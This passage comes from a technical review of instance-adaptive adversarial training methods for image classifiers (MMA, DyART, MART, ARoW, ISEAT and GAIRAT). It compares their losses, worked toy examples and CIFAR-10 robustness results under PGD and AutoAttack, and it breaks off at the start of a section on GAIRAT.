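Before an update, the network correctly classifies every perturbed image closer than δ\*, and the loss at δ\* is zero. If the update lowers the loss at δ\*, the network now classifies that point correctly too. If δ\* was the only boundary point at that distance and the update is small, the network now classifies everything up to that distance correctly, so the nearest boundary point is further away than before. If two boundary points were equally close, the update could push one away and draw the other nearer.

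For smooth functions, Ding and colleagues derive the gradient of the margin. When the ℓ2 norm measures length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), it simplifies to

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x,y) = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\delta^*, \theta)\|_2}\; \nabla_\theta L(\delta^*, \theta)$$

The formula in their proposition lacks the minus sign, but they correctly conclude that descending the loss at δ\* increases the margin. The fraction converts a change in loss into a distance, so where the loss rises steeply across the boundary, a given reduction in loss moves the boundary only a little.

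The result requires that δ\* is unique, that the norm and the loss are twice continuously differentiable near it, and that a matrix of their derivatives has full rank. The ℓ∞ norm is not smooth enough, and neither are ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that there is a direction in weight space along which lowering the loss at δ\* increases the margin. This covers one image at a time, but a real update uses a whole batch and may reduce the margins of some images.

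The logit margin loss causes a practical problem, because its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. Ding and colleagues replace it with a soft version that includes all the wrong classes:

$$L^{\text{soft}}(x,y) = \log \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j(x)} - z_y(x)$$

where z_j is the score of class j. This is never smaller than the original loss and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, or about 2.2 for CIFAR-10. It therefore reaches zero no later than the original, and the soft margin is a lower bound on the true one. It is zero exactly where the correct class has probability one half. An image with probabilities of 0.45 for the correct class and 0.30 and 0.25 for two others is already past the soft boundary, although the network still classifies it correctly.

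The gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of the soft loss multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class. On the soft boundary that factor is always one half, so training can use ordinary cross-entropy at the perturbed image.

### Finding the shortest perturbation

Ding and colleagues approximate δ\* with an attack that first runs PGD at some initial size and then keeps only the direction of the result. If the network misclassifies the perturbed image, the boundary lies between that image and the original. Otherwise the attack searches farther along the same direction, up to 1.05 times d_max. It then halves the interval ten times to locate the boundary.

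Take an invented image with a single pixel value, and suppose that the loss after a change of η is (η² − 30)/10, with η in units of 1/255. PGD at size 8 raises the value by 8, where the loss is 3.4, so the network is wrong and the search runs between 0 and 8:

| Halving | Interval | Midpoint | Loss at midpoint | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 4 | −1.4 | correct |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 0.6 | wrong |
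| 3 | 4 to 6 | 5 | −0.5 | correct |
| 4 | 5 to 6 | 5.5 | 0.025 | wrong |

After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.01 wide and contains the boundary at 5.48. Training then lowers the loss at that point. If the loss becomes (η² − 36)/10, its value at 5.48 is −0.6 and the margin grows to 6. In the next epoch, PGD starts at 5.48 and fails, so the search continues outwards.

The search can overestimate the margin by missing a nearer boundary in another direction. If lowering the pixel value by 3 also fooled the network, the true margin would be 3, but a search that only raises the value would still return 5.48.

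When Ding and colleagues trained only at the boundary, the loss became so flat around each image that δ\* was hard to find with PGD. They therefore added cross-entropy on all clean images, weighted one third against two thirds for the loss above. Without this term, a model trained at d_max = 32/255 had 53.70% robust accuracy at 8/255 under direct PGD attack, and 46.31% when the evaluation also included adversarial examples made for other models. With the term, the figures were 50.20% and 47.18%. The gap between the two evaluations was only 0.02 points for standard training at 8/255, so direct PGD attacks overstate the robustness of MMA models in particular.

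### What a fixed ε does to the margin

Ding and colleagues also use the margin to analyse standard adversarial training. Let ρ be the highest logit margin loss within ε of an image, and consider how far from the image the loss first reaches ρ. An update that lowers the highest loss within ε cannot shorten this distance. How the distance relates to the margin depends on ε:

- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is at most zero. The loss reaches it before or at the boundary, so the distance is a lower bound on the margin.
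- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and the distance is the margin itself.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is at least zero. The loss reaches it at or beyond the boundary, so the distance is an upper bound on the margin.

Raising an upper bound on the margin does not always raise the margin. Suppose ε is 8 and the loss at distance η is (2/3)(η − 5), so the margin is 5 and the highest loss within ε is 2. An update that changes the loss to (η − 4)/4 lowers the highest loss to 1, which is the goal of standard training, but it also lowers the margin to 4.

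If an image already resists every perturbation up to ε, the lower bound guarantees only that an update that lowers its highest loss over those perturbations keeps it robust at ε. Its margin can still fall, for example from 12 to 9 when ε is 8.

Standard training can still work on images with small margins. If it continues until the highest loss within ε is below zero, the margin exceeds ε, which is the goal of standard training. The theorem applies to single steps, and assumes that the attack is exact and that the update lowers the highest loss for that image. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues claim only an approximate version of the lower bound, for ε no larger than the soft margin.

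One testable prediction from the analysis is that training at a large ε should work better if ε starts small. On CIFAR-10, standard training at 24/255 reached only 10.90% clean accuracy, about the level of guessing. When ε grew linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.36% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.13%. With a final ε of 8/255, the gradual start made almost no difference (46.19% against 46.47%). On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the same schedule for every example did slightly better under ℓ∞ attacks than MMA training, so individual sizes brought no benefit there.

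### Results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues trained wide residual networks and attacked each test image with ten 100-step PGD runs and 310 examples made for other models. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. The column headings give the test ε in units of 1/255:

| | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
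| Standard, ε = 12/255 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 | 4.05 |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 | 3.25 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

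At 8/255, the best MMA model is less than a point ahead of standard training at that size. A second MMA run with the same d_max of 32/255 but another random start reached only 45.95%, so the difference is within the variation between runs. The benefit appears at larger sizes. At 16/255, MMA with d_max = 32/255 is 6.6 points ahead of the standard model trained at 8/255 and loses less than a point of clean accuracy. Standard training at 12/255 is almost as robust at 16/255 but loses seven points of clean accuracy.

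MMA training is also less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, than standard adversarial training is to ε. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by four points, while raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by sixteen. Most images cannot reach a margin of 32/255, but setting d_max that high does little harm because the method attacks each image at its current margin, not at d_max.

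TRADES does better than every MMA model at perturbation sizes up to 12/255. From 16/255 upward, it does slightly worse than the MMA model with d_max = 32/255. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model instead of training it in their own setting, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

All the attacks in this evaluation were versions of PGD, except for a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, which found no adversarial example that PGD had missed. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) retrained MMA with d_max = 32/255 on a wider network and evaluated it with AutoAttack, a harder test from Croce and Hein. MMA's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.02%, against 53.20% for standard training of the same network. MMA was also less robust at 2, 4, 12 and 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

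This removes the advantage at large sizes that Ding and colleagues had measured. Xu and colleagues were comparing MMA with their own method, and may have tuned MMA less carefully than its inventors would have. But they gave every method weight averaging, which Ding and colleagues do not list among their training settings. Xu and colleagues also chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD on held-out images, while Ding and colleagues used the average margin on held-out images, for the standard models as well as for MMA.

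### Is the average margin the right target?

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose margin exceeds ε, if misclassified images count as having a margin of zero. This ties the hinge to the test results through a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(d,\, d_{\max})\big] = \int_0^{d_{\max}} P(d > \varepsilon)\; d\varepsilon$$

The hinge is meant to increase the average margin, with each margin capped at d_max. This average equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, from zero to d_max. Maximizing it therefore weights every perturbation size in that range equally, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 test measures robust accuracy at a single size.

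Raising the average margin can conflict with raising robust accuracy. If four images all have margins of 7/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. If two instead have margins of 9/255 and the network misclassifies the other two, giving them margins of zero, the average margin falls to 4.5/255 but robust accuracy rises to 50%. For a test at 8/255, the most useful images to improve are those with margins just below 8/255, but the hinge gives them no priority over an image at 2/255 or 20/255.

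The area can also be used to check whether MMA training increases the average margin as intended. Joining the accuracies that Ding and colleagues measured at perturbation sizes from zero to 32/255 with straight lines gives an average margin of about 8.9/255 for MMA with d_max = 32/255, compared with 8.1/255 for standard training at 8/255, 8.8/255 for standard training at 16/255 and 9.3/255 for TRADES. MMA's average margin is therefore only slightly larger than that of standard training at 16/255, though MMA keeps far more clean accuracy. TRADES has a larger average margin than MMA, although it does not aim to increase the margin.

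The ℓ2 results are similar. Ding and colleagues estimated the margins of 1,000 test images with Carlini and Wagner's attack:

| | Clean | Mean margin | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 1.0 | 83.8 | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| Standard, ε = 2.5 | 65.2 | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| MMA, d_max = 2.0 | 84.2 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| MMA, d_max = 3.0 | 81.2 | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

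Standard training at ε = 2.5 gives the largest average margin, even though the model misclassifies a third of the images, because its margins on other images are very large. Standard training at ε = 1.0 and MMA with d_max = 2.0 have almost the same clean accuracy and almost the same margins throughout. Choosing one good ε for all images therefore works about as well as MMA here, but MMA avoids the search for that ε.

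Ding and colleagues argued that standard training neglects hard examples. They compared MMA at d_max = 3.0 with the less favourable standard model, trained at 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of sampled training images had margins below 0.05 under the standard model, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Much of that difference probably comes from images that the standard model misclassifies, since its test accuracy is 65% and MMA's is 82%. The lower quartiles in the table do not show that MMA protects the weakest images better than standard training at 1.0 does.

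An average over many attack sizes is a reasonable target when the size of future attacks is unknown, although weighting every size equally is itself a choice. This average is in principle the wrong target when the test uses only 8/255.

### Measuring how the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues measured directly what standard training does to individual margins. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin R changes during training:

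$$s = \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}, \theta) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}, \theta)\|_q}$$

Here φ is the correct class's lead in score over the best wrong class, x̂ is the nearest boundary point, and θ′(t) is the change in the weights. The numerator measures how fast the lead grows at x̂, and the denominator measures how steeply the lead changes with the input. If an update raises the lead at x̂ by 0.3, and the lead falls by 0.1 for each 1/255 of perturbation, the boundary moves away by about 3/255. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1. That norm is not smooth, but the formula still holds if φ is differentiable at x̂ and x̂ moves smoothly.

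They applied one step of standard adversarial training to a batch of CIFAR-10 images and computed how fast the decision boundary moved relative to each correctly classified image. Although the step had trained on these images, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of those with margins below 8/255 when the network had previously trained on clean images, and to 29.4% when it was already partly robust. This fits Ding and colleagues' warning about margins smaller than ε, but conflicts between images in the batch could also explain it, and the measurement does not separate the two causes.

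To reduce these backward movements, Xu and colleagues proposed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It adds to the clean cross-entropy a cost for each margin below a threshold r₀:

$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{for } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The cost function falls more steeply at small margins, so training should favour the images nearest the boundary. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes two margin-maximizing methods that both add a term to the classification loss to increase margins in the input space.

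DyART finds boundary points with a modified version of FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The original FAB needs a separate gradient for each class at every step. Xu and colleagues use a soft boundary like the one in MMA training, but closer to the true boundary, so each step needs only one gradient. They train only on points that pass a check for being locally nearest. A DyART training step with 20 search steps took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for standard training with ten-step PGD.

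In the same kind of one-step experiment, starting from the network that had trained on clean images, DyART reduced the share of backward movements among images with margins below 4/255 from 29.2% to 15.3%. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the test ε in units of 1/255, the fully trained wide networks gave:

| | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
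| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.10 | 78.68 | 71.67 | 54.78 | 36.26 | 21.55 |

DyART improves robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.5 points over standard training, with the same clean accuracy. It beats TRADES by 0.4 points in robust accuracy and 2.6 points in clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it improves on standard training by 1.6 points both on clean images and at 8/255.

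Giving small margins more weight does not explain the gain in robust accuracy, because the result at 8/255 is just as good when α is 0 and every margin below the threshold has the same weight. The weighting is also mild at α = 3. The weight is proportional to e^(−αR), so an image at the threshold of 16/255 has 0.83 times the weight of one on the boundary.

With α = 0, DyART's objective is nearly the same as the hinge in MMA training, yet its robust accuracy at 8/255 is more than ten points higher. The difference in threshold is unlikely to be the reason, since DyART still reached 53.50% with r₀ = 32/255 and α = 5. Xu and colleagues point out that MMA training treats the fraction in the margin gradient as a constant. An image whose loss is ten times steeper at the boundary should have a tenth of the weight in the update, but MMA training does not make this adjustment. The two methods also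 search for the boundary differently, and DyART discards the points that fail its check. Xu and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which accounts for the gap.

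## Changing the loss for examples the model gets wrong

IAAT and MMA training stop attacking an image while the network misclassifies it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presented evidence that attacking these images during training matters more for robustness than attacking most others. Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), attacks every image at the same ε and varies the loss according to how well the network classifies the clean image.

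### What misclassified images contribute

Zou and colleagues first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. It misclassified 13% of the training images without any attack. They took these images and an equal number of correctly classified ones, then retrained the network several times with a different treatment for one of the sets. They tested the retrained networks with PGD.

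When Zou and colleagues left the misclassified images unperturbed, robust accuracy fell sharply. Leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. A weak single-step attack on the misclassified images did almost as well as PGD. Changing the loss on those images had a much larger effect, and robust accuracy rose when the researchers added a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

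This is evidence against IAAT's treatment of misclassified images, and it is consistent with IAAT's loss of robust accuracy on ResNet-18. However, Zou and colleagues fixed the two sets before retraining, so an image stayed in the misclassified set even after the new network had learned to classify it. The experiment shows that hard images matter for robustness, but it does not show that an image needs a different loss whenever the network misclassifies it, as in MART.

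### The MART loss

MART starts from a count of errors. Every image adds one to the count if the network gets its attacked version x′ wrong. An image that the network misclassifies even when clean adds another one if the attack changes the prediction. Gradients cannot reduce a count directly, so MART replaces each condition with a smooth quantity:

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}} \; + \; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

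Here p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y is the correct class. Boosted cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. If the correct class has probability 0.30, the extra term is 0.92 when two wrong classes have 0.60 and 0.10, but 0.43 when they have 0.35 each. The second part of the loss is the TRADES penalty for a changed prediction, multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class on the clean example.

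Take two invented images with three classes, the correct one listed first, and λ = 5:

| | Confident image | Misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 |
| Probabilities under attack | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 2.12 | 4.89 |
| KL | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Weight, 1 − p_y(x) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Penalty | 0.40 | 1.68 |
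| Total loss | 2.52 | 6.57 |

The attack changes the confident image's probabilities more, so its penalty would be larger than the other image's without the weight. With the weight, its penalty is less than a quarter of the other image's.

MART applies its classification loss only to the attacked image and uses the clean image only in the penalty. If the model misclassifies the clean image, the penalty alone would encourage it to keep the same wrong prediction under attack, and only the boosted cross-entropy pulls the attacked prediction towards the correct class. The lack of a clean classification loss and the penalty's effect on misclassified images could both reduce clean accuracy.

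### Weighting by the probability under attack

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, proposed a similar loss called ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization). (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who measured distances between CIFAR-10 images.) ARoW uses the probability of the correct class under attack for the weight, and puts the classification loss on the clean image:

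$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{soft}}(p(x), y) + 2\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy with a softened label, which on CIFAR-10 gives 0.82 to the correct class and 0.02 to each of the others. The softening is the same for every image, whereas in customized adversarial training it depends on ε.

For the same two images, with the values of λ that Yang and colleagues chose for a wide network on CIFAR-10, the penalties are:

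| | Confident image | Misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| MART weight, 1 − p_y(x) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| MART penalty, λ = 5 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| ARoW weight, 1 − p_y(x′) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ARoW penalty, λ = 3 | 3.34 | 2.74 |

Both rules give the misclassified image a high weight. They differ on the confident one, which the network classifies correctly until the attack changes its decision. MART gives that change almost no weight, while ARoW penalizes it more heavily. Images like this account for the gap between clean and robust accuracy, so ARoW's weight seems better suited to a test of robust accuracy.

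Yang and colleagues derive their weight from a bound on the robust error, the share of inputs that some perturbation within ε makes the network get wrong. Let F(x) be the predicted class, and let z be a point within ε of x where the prediction differs from F(x), if there is one. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; P\big(F(x) \ne y\big) + P\big(F(x) \ne F(z) \;\text{ and }\; p_y(z) < \tfrac12\big)$$

The first term counts the clean errors, as in TRADES. In every other robust error, the network classifies the clean input correctly but gets z wrong. The prediction therefore changes, and the correct class, which is not the most likely at z, cannot have a probability above one half. Ignoring ties, these inputs all meet both conditions in the second term. With two classes, the bound equals the robust error. With more than two, it can count an input twice if the network misclassifies the clean version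 and the attack changes the prediction to another wrong class.

Yang and colleagues turn the bound into a loss by replacing the indicator of p_y(z) < ½ with 2(1 − p_y(x′)), which is never smaller. They also replace the indicator of a changed prediction with λ times the KL divergence, which can be much smaller. For example, changing the probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 flips the prediction, so the indicator is 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The final loss is therefore no longer a bound on the robust error, as they acknowledge.

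A second bound in the same paper leads to a weight of p_y(x), the opposite of MART's. Yang and colleagues call the resulting method CoW (confidence weighted regularization). The bound's proof assumes that a correct prediction always has a probability above one half, which is true only with two classes. With ten classes, a prediction can be correct with a probability just above 0.1, so the bound would need a factor of ten where the paper has two.

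### Higher scores under PGD than under AutoAttack

Yang and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with each loss, without extra data, and averaged the results of three runs. They used weight averaging for all the models, evaluating a running average of the weights from training instead of the latest weights.

| | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
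| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

MART does slightly better than standard training under PGD but is two points worse under AutoAttack and almost four points worse on clean images. On two other datasets, MART has higher AutoAttack accuracy than standard training (29.68% against 28.66% on CIFAR-100, and 49.95% against 47.66% on SVHN) but loses some clean accuracy.

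These figures come from the inventors of a competing method, who may have tuned MART less carefully than their own. They did give MART a smaller weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) on CIFAR-10 because it worked poorly with the usual value. At the usual value, weight averaging lowered MART's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.95% to 48.94% but raised standard training's from 51.35% to 53.98%. Without weight averaging, MART is only 0.4 points behind standard training. *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) repeats a result from earlier work in which MART reached 84.17% clean accuracy and 51.10% under AutoAttack, close to what Yang and colleagues found.

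Separate results for the four attacks in AutoAttack show where MART's apparent advantage disappears. The first two are both versions of PGD:

| | Cross-entropy | Scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.30 | 51.87 | 51.28 | 58.59 |
| CoW | 56.15 | 54.79 | 56.67 | 61.88 |
| ARoW | 56.37 | 55.17 | 56.69 | 63.50 |

The three methods are almost equal when the attack uses cross-entropy. Under the other three attacks, MART is three to five points behind ARoW. (MART's FAB figure is also below its AutoAttack figure, which cannot happen for a single model, so the two numbers probably come from different runs.)

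Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which the gradient is too close to zero to give PGD a useful direction. Results from Square Attack only partly support this explanation. If MART's gradients were useless, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have fooled the network on more images than PGD. It succeeded on fewer images than PGD with cross-entropy did. The results fit better with a milder failure, in which PGD can follow the gradient but ends up at the wrong points.

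Suppose two points lie within ε of an image. At the first, the probabilities are 0.35 for the correct class and 0.33 and 0.32 for two others. At the second, they are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Cross-entropy is 1.05 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so an attack that maximises it selects the first, where the network is still right. An attack that compares the correct class with the strongest wrong class selects the second and succeeds. MART may make points like the first more common, because for a given probability of the correct class, its boosted cross-entropy is lowest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong classes.

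The same risk exists whenever a method changes the training loss. Training can lower the loss at the points PGD finds by making the network robust, or by changing the network so that PGD finds less harmful points. Testing with nearly the same PGD attack doesn't show which of these happened. Yang and colleagues added to the problem by keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on the test images, which favours models that resist PGD in particular.

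Even ARoW gains less over TRADES under AutoAttack (0.8 points) than under PGD (1.6 points). With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, a wide network trained with ARoW reached 91.57% accuracy on clean images, 64.64% under PGD-20 and 60.91% under AutoAttack. A TRADES model trained on the same extra images, also with weight averaging, reached 90.47%, 63.06% and 60.57%. The gain was again 1.6 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack.

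### How much the ARoW weight adds

ARoW's advantage over TRADES under AutoAttack depends on weight averaging. Without it, TRADES has 53.16% accuracy under the attack and ARoW has 52.95%, although ARoW is still two points more accurate on clean images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the changing weights make the averaged models more diverse, but they do not test this.

Label softening explains little of ARoW's advantage over TRADES. ARoW leads by 0.5 points under AutoAttack when both methods use it and by 0.7 when neither does. A comparison on ResNet-18 at several values of λ also favours ARoW. TRADES had 82.41% accuracy on clean images and 49.63% under AutoAttack. ARoW matched the AutoAttack accuracy at λ = 2.5, with 85.30% on clean images, and matched the clean accuracy at λ = 5, with 51.33% under AutoAttack.

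The weight also seems to help the images it targets. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability that a standard adversarially trained network gave the correct class under attack. Under PGD-10, ARoW classified 166 more images correctly than TRADES, and 161 of these came from the groups where that probability was below 0.7. They did not repeat this comparison with TRADES under AutoAttack.

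Comparing CoW with ARoW helps show how much the choice of weight matters. CoW gives our confident image a weight of 0.90 and the misclassified one 0.30, so it emphasizes misclassified images much less than ARoW does. Yet its accuracy is within 0.4 points of ARoW's under every attack except Square Attack, and its clean accuracy is 88.53%. Yang and colleagues take CoW's lead over MART as a sign that MART's weight is poorly chosen. But CoW and ARoW also replace MART's boosted cross-entropy on attacked images with an ordinary classification loss on clean images, and this change may matter more than the weight.

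### Average loss and uneven vulnerability

ARoW responds to images that are vulnerable at a given moment. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, instead asked how the vulnerability of each image changes during standard adversarial training. They define it as the increase in loss that the attack causes:

$$\mathrm{AV}_i = L(x_i + \delta_i) - L(x_i)$$

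An increase of 1 means the probability of the correct class falls to 37% of its clean value, for example from 0.90 to 0.33.

For a small perturbation, an image's vulnerability, meaning the increase in its loss under attack, is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients at the image. Training lowers the total vulnerability over all images, so it can make some images more vulnerable if the vulnerability of others falls by more. If two images both have a vulnerability of 0.8, changing these values to 0.1 and 1.3 lowers the total from 1.6 to 1.4. In the published version, Li and Spratling call this a robust shortcut. A training attack that misses the worst perturbation makes the shortcut more likely, because gradients can then grow in directions that the attack does not use.

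They found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with a network similar to ResNet-18. While the overall loss under attack fell, average vulnerability rose among the most vulnerable tenth of the training images and fell below zero among the least vulnerable tenth. For a standard adversarially trained model, the two averages were 1.53 and −0.01. About 12% of the training images had a vulnerability of at least 1, and another 12% had zero or less.

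Li and Spratling also pushed each training image further along the direction that PGD had found. For about half of the images, the prediction did not change even at twice the usual perturbation size. For 14%, it never changed, although the altered images became unrecognisable to a person. They call this disordered robustness. For some of these images, the loss fell along the PGD direction and rose along a random one, so PGD had not found the most harmful direction. The true margins of such images may therefore be much smaller than measured.

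Li and Spratling tested whether uneven vulnerability contributes to robust overfitting by fine-tuning a trained network with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The penalty was the squared difference between the network's scores for the clean and attacked images. The share of training images with a vulnerability of at least 1 fell from 12.4% to 0.1%, and accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set rose from 51.78% to 55.95%. This is consistent with uneven vulnerability contributing to robust overfitting, but the penalty might help whichever images it is applied to. A fairer test would compare these results with those from applying the same penalty to a random tenth of each batch.

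Li and Spratling conclude from these findings that methods that attack robust images harder, such as IAAT, use the wrong strategy, because those images are already more robust than they need to be. But Fakorede and colleagues improved robustness to AutoAttack by using larger perturbation sizes for confidently classified images. Their result is evidence against such a general claim, even if part of the improvement came from using larger perturbations overall.

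### Smoothing the loss for vulnerable images

Li and Spratling's method is ISEAT (instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training). It first attacks each image with ten-step PGD. It then perturbs the network's weights θ by a small amount v in the direction that raises the batch's loss. This second step comes from an existing method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. ISEAT then minimises

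$$L(x_i + \delta_i;\, \theta + v) + \lambda\, w_i\, \big\| f(x_i + \delta_i;\, \theta + v) - f(x_i;\, \theta) \big\|_2^2, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{r_i}{m}$$

where f gives the scores before they become probabilities, m is the batch size, and r_i is the image's rank by vulnerability, with 0 for the most vulnerable. Vulnerability here includes the effect of v. In a batch of four images, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Because they depend only on rank, the sum of the weights stays the same even if every image becomes less vulnerable.

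Ignoring v, the attack raises the loss by 1.10 on our confident image and by 1.79 on the misclassified one, so ISEAT would give the misclassified image the higher weight. The change in cross-entropy depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after the attack. A fall from 0.30 to 0.05 therefore raises the loss more than a fall from 0.90 to 0.30, although only the second changes a correct decision.

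Li and Spratling chose to weight this penalty instead of the whole loss because earlier work had found that networks trained with a weighted loss overfit to the training attack and only appear robust. The published version gives these results on CIFAR-10:

| | Extra data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | none | 85.90 | 53.42 |
| WideResNet-34-10, ISEAT | none | 86.02 | 56.54 |
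| WideResNet-34-10, standard, stronger augmentation | none | 87.03 | 54.16 |
| WideResNet-34-10, ISEAT, stronger augmentation | none | 88.50 | 59.32 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard method for extra data | 500,000 images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ISEAT | 500,000 images | 90.59 | 61.55 |

Stronger augmentation is a set of random image changes designed for adversarial training. With it, ISEAT trained for 400 epochs and standard training ran for 200, because longer training made the standard model worse. Li and Spratling report 60.95% accuracy under PGD-20 for ISEAT without extra data, compared with 59.10% for SLORE-MART, a method from 2024. They list no PGD-20 result for standard training, so it is unclear whether ISEAT also gains more under PGD than under AutoAttack.

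On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 25.12% to 28.17%, but clean accuracy fell by three points. On SVHN, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 6.6 points and clean accuracy by half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, ISEAT almost removed robust overfitting. Robust accuracy fell from 18.17% at the best checkpoint to 12.27% at the end with standard training, but only from 20.55% to 20.17% with ISEAT.

ISEAT may limit the fall in robust accuracy late in training mainly through its weight perturbation, which is present at every value of λ, rather than by making vulnerability more even. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 5.20 points between the best and last checkpoints with standard training, but by only 0.98 points with ISEAT at a very small λ of 0.005. The standard deviation of vulnerability hardly changed, from 0.322 with standard training to 0.293 with ISEAT.

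An ablation measures the contribution of the individual weights directly. Li and Spratling fine-tuned the same wide network with different parts of the method and tested each version with AutoAttack:

| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.90 | 53.42 |
| Weight perturbation only | 86.04 | 55.26 |
| Weight perturbation and the same penalty weight for every image | 85.15 | 56.20 |
| Weight perturbation and penalty on the most vulnerable tenth | 85.53 | 56.36 |
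| ISEAT, penalty weighted by rank | 85.63 | 56.46 |

The individual weights contribute 0.26 of the three points that ISEAT gains. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.19 points for equal weights and 0.14 for ISEAT, so this difference could be chance. It may also come from a weaker overall penalty rather than from treating images differently. ISEAT's weights average about one half, so if the version with equal weights used a weight of 1 and the same λ, its total penalty was about twice as large. A uniform penalty of half the strength might have done just as well.

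## Weighting examples by how close they are to the decision boundary

Li and Spratling weight only the penalty in their loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced GAIRAT, a prominent method that weights the whole loss. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who proposed TRADES.) GAIRAT attacks every image at the same ε, then multiplies each image's loss by a weight that is larger when PGD needs fewer steps to fool the network.

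### The capacity argument

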